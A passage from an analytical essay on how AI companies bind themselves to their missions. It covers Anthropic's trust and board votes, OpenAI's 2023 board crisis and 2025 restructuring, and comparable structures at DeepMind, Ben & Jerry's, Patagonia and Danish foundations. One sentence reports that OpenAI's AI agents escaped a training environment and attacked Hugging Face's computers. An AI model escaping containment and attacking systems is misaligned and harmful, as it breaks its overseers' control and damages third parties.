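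Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the LTBT. This is probably correct. The original design had a route around the trustees, and Popular AI describes Class E, the employees' stock, as voting on "specified protections". Anthropic would have little need for such a class if the founders could change everything alone. How much protection the employees' vote adds depends on the majority it requires.

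Outside investors have lost much of their influence over the failsafe. If the failsafe still counts general votes, outside investors cannot reach a supermajority without the founders, who hold more than half. Under the old 85% threshold, the founders would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A vote.

Employees may not be a very independent check on the founders. Many own shares that would lose value if the trustees blocked a profitable product, and all of them work for the managers whose plan the trustees had blocked. Rijo found that employees also lose their voting stock if they leave for a competitor. But many joined Anthropic because of its mission, and the founders would have to persuade a large group of people who know the company well, some of whom might leave or talk to journalists if they disagreed.

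Outsiders could not check much of this before the listing. On 22 October the trust was still operating under undisclosed provisions, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article. Four days later Anthropic filed its trust agreement, founder agreement, charter documents and bylaws with its prospectus. Rijo's inventory of the 33 exhibits does not name two other contracts. One is the voting agreement that loops had asked Anthropic to publish in case it bound the trustees to choose directors in a certain way. It may have ended with the listing, as such agreements usually do. The other governs the trustees' access to information. Anthropic also blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts, including the revenue targets on which some of Google's funding depends, so readers can't tell how much pressure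 those targets put on the board.

### A vote to drop a red line

Suppose the Pentagon offers Anthropic a $5 billion contract if it drops its ban on fully autonomous weapons, and management wants to accept. The ban is in a usage policy, which management can probably change without the board's approval. But the change is controversial, so the chief executive asks the board to vote on it.

One of the LTBT's four seats is vacant, so the board has six directors, as it did in early October 2026. The three directors the LTBT did not choose support the change. Under the September charter, the chief executive breaks a tie if he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the vote. If this rule still applies after the listing, the result depends on whether the vacant seat is filled and how united the LTBT's directors are.

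| LTBT's directors | Votes to drop the ban | Votes to keep it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, all opposed | 3 | 3 | The chief executive breaks the tie and the ban goes |
| Four, all opposed | 3 | 4 | The ban stays |
| Three, one of them in favour | 4 | 2 | The ban goes |
| Four, one of them in favour | 4 | 3 | The ban goes |

The vacancy alone is enough to turn a narrow defeat for management into a victory. Even with all four seats filled, the LTBT's directors can keep the ban only if they all vote together or win over another director. They might split, because they owe their duties to the company and its stockholders and do not take orders from the trustees.

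The three opponents could delay a decision by staying away from the meeting, because a Delaware board of seven by default needs four directors present to act, unless the bylaws set a lower number.

Meanwhile, the trustees could fill the vacant seat. The LTBT is the only holder of Class T stock, so it can probably elect a director by signing a document, without calling a stockholders' meeting. This could take a day if the trustees already have a candidate, or weeks or months if they have to find one, check for conflicts of interest and persuade that person to join during a fight.

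Suppose Anthropic drops the ban on Monday, signs the contract with the Pentagon on Tuesday and gets its new director on Friday. The board could then restore the ban by four votes to three, but Anthropic would still have to renegotiate the contract, break it or wait for it to expire. The trustees may not hear of the plan in time unless a director warns them, because a change to the usage policy seems much less likely to require notice than the transfer of a model.

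If a director appointed by the LTBT had voted to drop the ban, the trustees could replace that director. A new board majority could then dismiss the chief executive. The founders might then ask employees to help them overrule the trustees. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave. The trustees' power to replace directors is therefore most effective when the staff agree with them.

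The trustees would be in a much better position if the decision came under the RSP and relied mainly on marginal risk. Anthropic would then need their approval of the Risk Report before going ahead, and they could refuse without appointing or removing anyone. A rule requiring their consent before the company loosened a red line would give them the same advantage.

### The record so far

The trustees have been slow to fill board seats. Anthropic had expected them to elect their first director in 2023, but they didn't elect Jay Kreps, a software executive, until 2024. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed in 2025. According to loops, who worked it out by elimination, they also chose Chris Liddell, a former official in Trump's White House. On 14 April 2026 they appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

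Narasimhan's appointment in April gave the LTBT's directors an actual majority for the first time, within the four years that Anthropic had promised. They could probably have had one sooner, because Anthropic raised $13 billion in one funding round in September 2025, more than twice the charter's $6 billion milestone. Anthropic had replaced its pause promise seven weeks before the appointment. Kreps resigned in May, ending the majority after little more than a month. His seat was still empty on 7 October, when loops urged the trustees to fill it.

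The trustees themselves have also changed a great deal. The first five were:

- Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND
- Kanika Bahl, who ran the development charity Evidence Action
- Neil Buddy Shah, who ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, a safety research group
- Zach Robinson, who ran the charity Effective Ventures US

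By October 2026 Shah, who chairs the trust, was the only one of the original trustees left. Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank, had joined in 2025. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026, and the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. One seat was vacant. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that its last occupant, the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, became a trustee in January 2026 and left in August to be Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

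The trustees seem to have made no public statement at the time about the Pentagon dispute or the rewriting of the RSP. They may have given strong advice in private, but outsiders can't know whether they objected to either decision or approved of both.

Their most prominent public contribution is a closing commentary in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). Anthropic publishes this report and plans to do so every year, which goes beyond what Delaware law requires. The company assesses itself against five goals, which it calls pillars:

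1. Researchers solve the technical problems of AI safety.
2. Safety becomes a universal practice, with laws to back it up.
3. AI strengthens democracy and global stability.
4. AI expands prosperity and human flourishing.
5. Everyone shares in the benefits of AI.

In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes of the company's progress that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". Her examples are mostly about useful applications. Claude helped teams responding to Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and found more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software. A company that treated safety as a product feature would also be glad to provide these real benefits, so they are little evidence of whether Anthropic turns down profitable business. The trustees' commentary takes up two pages, compared with twelve for Anthropic's assessment of itself. The commentary would be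 more useful as a check if it listed the decisions on which the trustees had advised the company and any on which the company had overruled them.

### How much protection the trust offers

The best argument for the LTBT is that its trustees gain nothing when Anthropic breaks a promise. A director they choose can vote against a $5 billion contract without fear of being dismissed by people who wanted a share of the money. The trustees can also correct mistakes, which a fixed rule can't do. The LTBT is an example of an independent outsider whose consent makes a promise more durable, although the trustees choose directors and don't usually decide on the promise itself.

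The listing has made this protection less important in one way, because investors can no longer outvote the founders and so can't force the company to drop a safety policy by electing new directors. They can still sell their shares, and lenders and suppliers can still demand payment. The greater risk now is that the founders change their minds, either because they need revenue to pay for computing power or because they come to believe the company must stay ahead no matter what. Inside the company, the LTBT's directors are the main obstacle to such a change. If the founders can remove that obstacle with the employees' help, the trust protects Anthropic better against outsiders than against its own leaders.

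Anthropic describes the co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Their refusal of the Pentagon's terms somewhat supports this, since they kept the red lines without being forced to. Their control may protect the mission as long as their judgment is good, but it makes the safeguard depend on the people it would have to restrain if their judgment failed.

Critics also object that the trustees depend on management for information. The directors the trustees appoint partly make up for this, because directors have a legal right to inspect company records. But directors meet only occasionally, and management largely decides what goes into the board papers. The power to request an outside review of a Risk Report helps more, because a reviewer without a financial interest in Anthropic can look for problems that nobody has mentioned to the trustees.

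Cuéllar left the trust and then took an executive job at Anthropic. Trustees may not hold Anthropic shares, but a trustee who hopes to work for the company later still has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers. There is no evidence that this influenced Cuéllar, and he was right to leave the trust before taking the job. A waiting period of a year or two between the roles would reduce the temptation for future trustees.

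The trustees' lack of safety expertise is harder to dismiss. Mowshowitz thinks the LTBT looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. Unlike Christiano, none of the four trustees in October 2026 had made a career in AI safety research. Stubbs comes closest to being a technical expert, since he sits on JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence and technology. The board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell, neither of whom is an AI researcher.

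The trustees' main task is to choose directors, and knowledge of governments, economies and large institutions helps with that. They can also call on experts. But when they have to approve a Risk Report that relies on marginal risk, they must judge a technical argument from a company that wants to go ahead. People who can't find the weak points in such an argument will tend to defer to the company or to reviewers, so it would help if at least one trustee could find them.

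The trustees' judgment will matter more after the founders leave. Mowshowitz expects the LTBT to run Anthropic once the founders' share is gone, because the directors it appoints would still be a majority and no single group would hold most of the other votes. Five people who choose their own successors, and whom the public can't elect or dismiss, would then control one of the world's most powerful AI developers.

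## Control by foundations, charities and independent boards

As far as outsiders know, Anthropic's trustees have never used their powers against the company's managers. OpenAI's nonprofit board did so in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned five days later, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

### Formal and effective control

A body has mission control over a company if it has the legal power to appoint the company's leaders, or veto their decisions, for the sake of a purpose. It has effective control if it can also enforce its own decisions and keep them from being reversed.

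An owner with the legal power to control a company also needs information, staff, capital and the will to act. Lacking just one of these can make the legal power useless. Suppose a charity devoted to patient safety owns all the voting shares of a firm that sells software for reading X-rays, and can dismiss the firm's managers whenever it likes. If the managers choose which test results the charity sees, it may never learn that the software misses tumours. Without a radiologist on its staff, it can't tell whether the managers' explanation is sound. If the firm's bank will call in its loans when the chief executive leaves, dismissing him may bankrupt the firm. The charity's directors may also not want to confront a man they like.

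### OpenAI's first structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. By 2019 it wanted far more computing power than donors would pay for, so it set up a company that could take investors' money while the nonprofit's board stayed in control. The company capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond the caps belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI warned investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

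On paper, OpenAI's board had more power than Anthropic's trustees have now. It could run the company directly rather than choose others to run it, and no stockholder could vote it out. Most directors had to be independent, meaning they owned no part of the company. Microsoft, the largest investor, had a licence to OpenAI's technology that excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. The board would decide when OpenAI had built AGI.

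### Why the board lost in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors removed Altman, saying without giving examples that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, which had reportedly committed about $13 billion, heard the news minutes before the public. Greg Brockman, the company's president, was removed as board chair and resigned. By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to both men and to any colleagues who followed them, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board stepped down. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it although he had voted for the dismissal. On Tuesday night, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, with a new board that kept only one of the four directors who had removed him.

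No court had overruled the directors. A law firm that reviewed the episode concluded in March 2024 that they had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not prompted the decision. The episode therefore reveals little about whether OpenAI would put its mission before profit, though it is a good test of whether the board controlled the company.

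The board was short of information and capital. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. OpenAI ran on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft already had the right to use its models, so the staff could have resumed much of their work at Microsoft. The directors were willing to act but did not explain their reasons, which gave employees little reason to put the board's decision ahead of their loyalty to Altman and their own financial interests. A planned share sale, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, would have let many of them sell some of their shares.

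Microsoft's offer also made the employees' threat to quit credible. Someone who quit alone would have given up valuable shares and a good job. But signing became easier as more colleagues signed, because the shares would be worth less if most of the staff left, and those who left could do similar work together elsewhere.

Many employees may sincerely have thought that bringing Altman back was better for humanity as well as for themselves, so their support for him doesn't show that they opposed the mission. Toner reportedly told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with the mission, which is true if the company has become dangerous. But the collapse would have moved the staff to Microsoft, where no nonprofit had any say over them, so the board would have lost control of the technology by carrying out its most powerful threat.

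Employees have also defended the mission. In 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief opposing the nonprofit's loss of control. Until May 2024, OpenAI had made departing staff agree not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. Such agreements deprive a board of information that managers want to withhold. Altman apologised and the company released former employees from the terms, so the twelve could speak more freely than they might have a year earlier.

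### The restructuring of October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business. The business would become a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit would become a separate charity for health, education and science. Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, were already examining OpenAI's plans because it was a Delaware nonprofit with most of its assets in California. OpenAI (2025) told Bonta in May that it "is and will remain fully compliant" with its legal obligations, and announced the same month that the nonprofit would stay in control.

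The deal closed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters (2025). It gave up its right to profits above the caps in exchange. It also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Microsoft got 27% (Virginia Business, *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, 2025).

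The two attorneys general agreed, on certain conditions, not to object. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out these conditions as a contract. Only the foundation, through its Class N shares, may appoint the company's directors. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself, or weaken the Class N rights. California gets at least 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to such a change, and may hire experts to examine it at the foundation's expense. Neither side can end the contract alone.

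One condition goes further than ordinary public benefit law, which requires directors to balance several interests. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". This works much like what Raz calls an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. Managers can't remove the rule on their own because it is in the company's charter.

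The rule's reach depends largely on what "safety and security" means. It clearly covers a decision to release a model that could help build a weapon, but less clearly covers a contract to profile a country's residents, which the company might call an ordinary commercial decision. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and several legal advocates, Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule does not expressly cover other decisions in which money and mission conflict, such as lobbying. The group still judged the outcome much better than OpenAI's original proposal, though worse than the 2019 structure.

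The foundation no longer has a special right to govern AGI, and Microsoft's licence now covers AGI. OpenAI kept its older charter, a statement of principles separate from its certificate of incorporation. In it, OpenAI promised that if a careful rival came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that rival and help it instead. But the company only has to publish these principles. As Not For Private Gain pointed out, the promise would have to be in the certificate of incorporation to bind the company legally.

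### The power to stop a release

The OpenAI foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Management therefore can't prevent the committee from halting a release by rewriting the thresholds. This veto is broader than the one Anthropic's trustees have.

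The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he may attend all its board meetings and receives whatever its directors receive, including any further information about safety. This solves part of the information problem, but the committee may still lack the people to use what it learns. The California agreement obliges the company to supply, free of charge, the staff and technology that the foundation reasonably needs, and the foundation's board settles disagreements about what is reasonable. The agreement doesn't oblige the foundation to ask for anything. However, *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October 2026, says that the foundation must properly staff the committee. *Not For Private Gain* called it unrealistic to expect part-time directors to oversee thousands of employees without full-time help.

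The company's own safety staff matter too, because the committee depends on their work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

It is harder to judge whether the foundation would use its power against the company, because nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board and would have to appoint, supervise and if necessary dismiss themselves. Delaware required at least two directors who serve only the foundation. Kolter was the first, and Paul Christiano, a former Anthropic trustee, became the second in September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he joined the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

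Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, so the committee now has someone who can find weak points in a technical argument. He is also probably hard to reassure. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked the public to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

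Some directors have further conflicts of interest. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, owned shares in the chipmaker Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it about two months after the restructuring. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, also runs a software company that is a partner of OpenAI.

The foundation itself could lose a lot of money by halting a release. At the end of 2025 it held company shares worth $140.2 billion and rights to another $26.8 billion, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It had started the year with about $14 million and gave away $41 million. If a halt cut the company's value by 5%, the foundation would lose $7 billion on its shares alone, about 170 times that year's grants. The directors would not lose this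 money personally, but they could tell themselves that it would have cured diseases and conclude that the mission favours the release. The warrant adds to the temptation because it pays out only if the share price grows by an average of about 17% a year for 15 years.

Investors also have a little power over the board. Not For Private Gain found that stockholders can remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the foundation voted its original 26% against a removal, the removal would need about 90% of the remaining votes, and Microsoft alone could block it. New share issues weaken this protection by shrinking the foundation's stake.

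Robert Weissman, a co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. Little evidence has emerged since then. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributed the delay to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised. Employees, who had defeated the board three years earlier, therefore helped to stop a release, and their warning suggests that the committee did not have to overrule a united company. Stopping a model that both managers and researchers wanted to sell would be much better evidence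 that the committee has effective control.

### Who can take OpenAI to court

The Delaware Department of Justice describes the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit as "all of humanity". Because such a broad group can't go to court itself, the state's attorney general represents it. She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can sue if the foundation's directors neglect their duties, for instance by allowing the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Bonta can also sue in San Francisco if OpenAI breaches its agreement with him. No one has identified a similar public enforcer for Anthropic's trust, so this is an advantage of OpenAI's structure.

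But attorneys general have their own interests. The first condition in the California agreement is that OpenAI keep its headquarters in the state, where it provides thousands of jobs. An official who wants to keep those jobs has a reason not to press the company too hard. In 2002 the trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey, and that funds a school for poor children, tried to sell the company. The plan frightened the town, and Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, persuaded a court to block the sale. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, estimated that blocking it cost the trust about $850 million. The case showed that a public official can stop a multi-billion-dollar deal, though arguably not for the benefit of the children the trust was meant to serve.

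*OpenAI Report Card* reports that California has begun to investigate a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a training environment and attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The response from Bonta's office will be better evidence of how this kind of oversight works than the agreement is.

Elon Musk tried to enforce the original mission himself. He had co-founded OpenAI and contributed $38 million in its first years, and he accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back. Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion, and he wanted the court to remove both men and dismantle the for-profit company (Ruwitch, 2026). On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury took about two hours to find that he had missed the three-year deadline to sue, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted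 the verdict (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose (Fortune, 2026).

Musk's lawyers reserved the right to appeal, but the judge thought an appeal would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact. This kind of deadline for suing suits a broken contract better than a mission that erodes over many years. The first small changes give a plaintiff little to show a court, and the deadline may have passed by the time the change is unmistakable.

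### DeepMind's promised board

When Google bought the London AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders negotiated an ethics board and a ban on military uses of their technology as conditions of the sale. Hal Hodson reported in The Economist's magazine *1843* in 2019 that they had also signed an agreement giving the ethics board control over any AGI they built. Google never published the board's members or decisions, and the board seems to have met very rarely.

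The founders then spent years seeking more independence. They considered a legal structure used by charities, which have no shareholders, and argued that a single corporation should not control such powerful technology. Google ended the talks in 2021, Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal that May. Google was in a strong position to do so because DeepMind had lost £477 million in 2019 and its parent company had written off £1.1 billion of its debt. Independence would have required finding that much money elsewhere and persuading Google to sell.

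In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI team. The following year about 200 DeepMind employees, perhaps a twentieth of the staff, signed a letter asking Google to stop supplying military organisations and to create a new body to prevent such work. At OpenAI, by contrast, nearly all the staff had threatened to leave at once, and a rich employer was ready to hire them. Google did not agree to the letter's demands, and later dropped its own weapons pledge.

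### Ben & Jerry's and its owners

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, the Vermont ice cream maker, for $326 million in 2000, the merger agreement created an independent board with primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. Most of the board's members choose their own successors, so Unilever could not simply fill it with its own employees. But Unilever kept control of finance and operations, and it appointed the chief executive after consulting the board.

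For two decades the arrangement worked fairly well, partly because the activism helped sell ice cream. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in Israeli settlements in occupied Palestinian territory. Several American states withdrew investments from Unilever in response. In 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local licensee, who kept selling in the settlements. Ben & Jerry's board sued and asked for an injunction. A federal judge refused because the board had not shown that the sale would do irreparable harm, and the two sides settled that December.

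The board sued again in 2024, alleging that Unilever had stopped the company from speaking in support of Palestinians. It later added that Unilever had removed the chief executive, David Stever, for supporting the mission, without the consultation the contract required. Unilever denied wrongdoing. Jerry Greenfield, a co-founder, resigned in September 2025, saying the company had lost its independence. That December, Unilever separated its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which inherited the dispute. Within days, new governance rules limited directors to nine years' service, which made the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two colleagues ineligible. The directors disputed the company's right to do this.

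The right to sue gave Ben & Jerry's independent board bargaining power that DeepMind's ethics board never had. However, the board could only object after Unilever had acted, because Unilever held the money and employed the people who carried out decisions. A lawsuit takes months or years, while a new licensee can start selling ice cream immediately.

### Patagonia's purpose trust

The outdoor clothing company Patagonia changed owners in September 2022 so that nobody could get rich by voting to abandon its purpose. The family of its founder, Yvon Chouinard, had owned the company, which was worth about $3 billion. They gave all the voting shares, 2% of the total, to a purpose trust that elects the directors and must approve changes to the company's charter. The other 98% went to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that spends the company's spare profits on the environment.

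Holdfast needs dividends, so it has an interest in profit, but it can't vote the trustees out to get more. This separates votes from money much as Anthropic's share classes do, but Patagonia has no outside investors who need a return. Patagonia could do this because it had long been profitable and did not need billions of dollars in new capital. The family still helps guide the trust, so the structure has not yet been tested without the people whose values it is meant to preserve.

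### Denmark's foundation-owned firms

Researchers looking for longer-term evidence have mostly studied Denmark, where foundations control some of the largest companies. An industrial foundation is a nonprofit with no owners that controls an ordinary business. Its founder can't take the shares back, and its board usually has to keep the business going and give surplus income to charity. The foundation can change its charter only with the permission of the authorities, who may also dismiss unfit directors. Such firms are rare in America, largely because a 1969 law generally stops a private foundation from owning more than 20% of a business. The limit does not apply to OpenAI's foundation, which is legally a public charity.

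The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28% of the shares in the drug maker Novo Nordisk and about 77% of the votes. In 2025, after the company had lost ground in the market for weight-loss drugs, the foundation demanded a faster and larger change to the board than the board wanted. The chair and six other directors left. In November stockholders elected the foundation's candidates, led by its own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of the company. Unlike OpenAI's nonprofit, the foundation had the votes, plenty of money and a leader who had run the company, and no outside funder could reverse its decision. But it used its control to improve the business, so the episode doesn't show that it would give up profit for a principle.

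Carlsberg's founder, J. C. Jacobsen, set up a foundation in 1876 to support science, and left it his brewery. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters elects the foundation's directors from among the academy's members, so they don't owe their seats to the brewery's managers or investors. Jacobsen wanted the brewery to perfect the art of making beer regardless of immediate profit. The foundation's original rules required it to own most of the shares, which eventually limited how much capital Carlsberg could raise. In 2007, before a large takeover, the foundation changed its charter to let it own as little as a quarter of the shares, provided it kept a majority of the votes.

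### What the research shows

*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004), by Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose, found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange did at least as well as other listed firms on accounting profits, stock market value and risk-adjusted returns. Economists might expect foundation-owned firms to do badly, because no owner gets richer when they do well. Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has spent three decades testing this expectation.

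Thomsen and colleagues (2018) found in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* that Danish foundations kept their shares for longer than other owners, and that foundation-owned companies borrowed less, replaced managers less often and survived longer. Advocates of foundation ownership often cite an estimate that about 60% of such companies survive for 40 years, compared with about 10% of others. Børsting and Thomsen (2017) found in *Foundation Ownership, Reputation, and Labour* that these companies had better reputations and were more generous and stable employers.

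Thomsen and the legal scholar Henry Hansmann produced the result most relevant to OpenAI, using data on 110 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. They measured "managerial distance", roughly how separate a foundation's board is from the company's in its members and operation, and found that companies performed better when the distance was greater. They suggested that a separate board behaves more like an owner and judges managers by their results. OpenAI has very little distance, with nine shared directors out of eleven. The correlation doesn't show that separating the boards caused the better performance, since well-run companies may also be more willing to accept independent oversight.

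Selection is a problem for all of these comparisons. Founders usually give a foundation a company that is already profitable, because an unprofitable one would be of no use to the foundation. As a hypothetical example, suppose strong firms have a 60% chance of surviving 40 years and weak firms a 5% chance, whoever owns them. If founders donate only strong firms, and one in ten of the remaining firms is strong, 60% of the foundation-owned firms will survive and about 10% of the others. That gap is as large as the one advocates cite, even though ownership has no effect in this example. Researchers can compare firms of similar size and industry, but they can't easily measure how good a company was before its founder gave it away.

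The studies also contain little about other countries' laws, and they mostly measure profit, stability and survival. A brewery owned by a foundation can last for 150 years without ever refusing a profitable customer on principle. Thomsen's findings therefore show that a company can survive and make money without profit-seeking owners, but they don't show that its owners will enforce a costly limit.

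### Is formal control plus a stated mission enough?

A clear mission and formal control are not enough to bind a company. The argument for relying on formal control is that a company's leaders will follow the mission if a body devoted to it can replace them. OpenAI's board had a clear mission and as much formal control as the law could give it, but its decision to remove the chief executive lasted less than a week. The other cases help to show what else matters.

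| Case | Who appoints | Who can amend | Who can sue | Who holds the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019–2025 | The nonprofit's board, which chose its own members | The same board | Attorneys general | Microsoft, other investors and staff, up to the caps |
| OpenAI since 2025 | The foundation, whose board largely overlaps with the company's | The company, with the foundation's approval | Attorneys general; large stockholders | The foundation about a quarter at first; investors and staff the rest |
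| DeepMind's ethics board | Google and DeepMind | In practice, Google | Apparently nobody outside | Google |
| Ben & Jerry's | The independent board fills most of its own seats; the owner picks the chief executive | Disputed | The independent board | The owner |
| Patagonia | The purpose trust | Nobody without the trust's approval | Whoever the trust's terms allow | A nonprofit without votes |
| Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg | Foundations with most of the votes | The foundations, with official permission | Danish authorities; stockholders | The foundations more than a quarter; other stockholders the rest |

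In the structures that have lasted, people who would profit from abandoning the mission can't outvote its guardians, but this can't be the whole explanation because it is also true of OpenAI. Patagonia and the Danish companies were profitable before their founders gave them away and could pay for most of their growth themselves, so a bank or business partner who disliked a decision could not have ruined them in a weekend. The Danish foundations also need an outsider's permission to change their purpose, so their boards can't abandon it on their own.

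Their missions are also easier to keep. Making good beer, funding science and selling durable jackets rarely require a company to turn down its largest customer. Ben & Jerry's mission did conflict with its owner's interests, and the mission's guardians, who did not control the money, lost influence. An AI company that promises to hold back dangerous models has a mission more like Ben & Jerry's than Carlsberg's, and one that costs far more to keep.

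OpenAI also needs outside money much more than a brewery does. It raised $122 billion in March 2026, including $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported that the company confidentially filed papers for a stock market listing in June but had not decided when to list. The foundation can refuse to let investors appoint directors, but it can't make them pay for the next data centre if its safety committee keeps halting releases. Almost all of the foundation's own wealth is also in shares of the company whose releases it would be halting.

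## Public pledges and when the law enforces them

Most of the people who would be harmed by a dangerous AI model own no shares in the company that built it and cannot choose its directors. But they can read the company's public promises and complain if it breaks them. Sometimes a regulator or a court can then make the company keep them or pay a penalty.

### How a pledge works without a law

A pledge gives employees, customers and journalists a standard for judging a company. Suppose an AI company that has never mentioned military work sells a system for choosing bombing targets. A journalist can report the sale, but readers have to decide for themselves whether the company did anything wrong. If the company had pledged never to build weapons, the journalist could quote the pledge in the same story, and employees who joined because of the pledge could demand an explanation. A company that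 makes a pledge therefore risks its reputation if it breaks it.

This works only if people agree on what would count as a breach. In 2023 AI companies told the White House that they "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", a promise so vague that almost nothing would breach it. The Roadmap goal that Anthropic met in October 2026 was much more precise. The company had until 1 January 2027 to match its paid outside testers at finding holes in its filters on chemical and biological weapons.

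Outsiders also have to be able to notice a breach. Anthropic itself ran the comparison that showed it had met this goal. Williams and Freund write that the RSP has more checks, because employees can report violations anonymously and a third party reviews each year whether the company has followed its main procedures.

Military use is much harder to check. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety, recounts that journalists asked Dario Amodei about Claude's possible role in an attack that reportedly killed around 120 children during the American campaign against Iran. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a person had made the final decision. A company can therefore also use a specific pledge to defend conduct that horrifies people, by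 showing that it never promised to refuse it.

Finally, a pledge needs an audience that reacts. In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP was binding on the company. When he accused Anthropic of breaking a vaguer promise not to advance AI capabilities, they replied that the RSP was the explicit commitment he should hold the company to. They made the policy sound firmer than its text, which the board could always amend.

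Williams and Freund acknowledged that some people stopped trusting Anthropic's commitments when it dropped its pause promise in February 2026. But the company's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first quarter and the third, so the people who felt let down were apparently not the ones who pay for most of Claude's use.

### Checking the pledges of 2023 and 2024

Fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* broke the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

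The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple came last with 13%. Every company met the indicator for reporting what its models can do, which also helps market them. The average score for protecting model weights from theft was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

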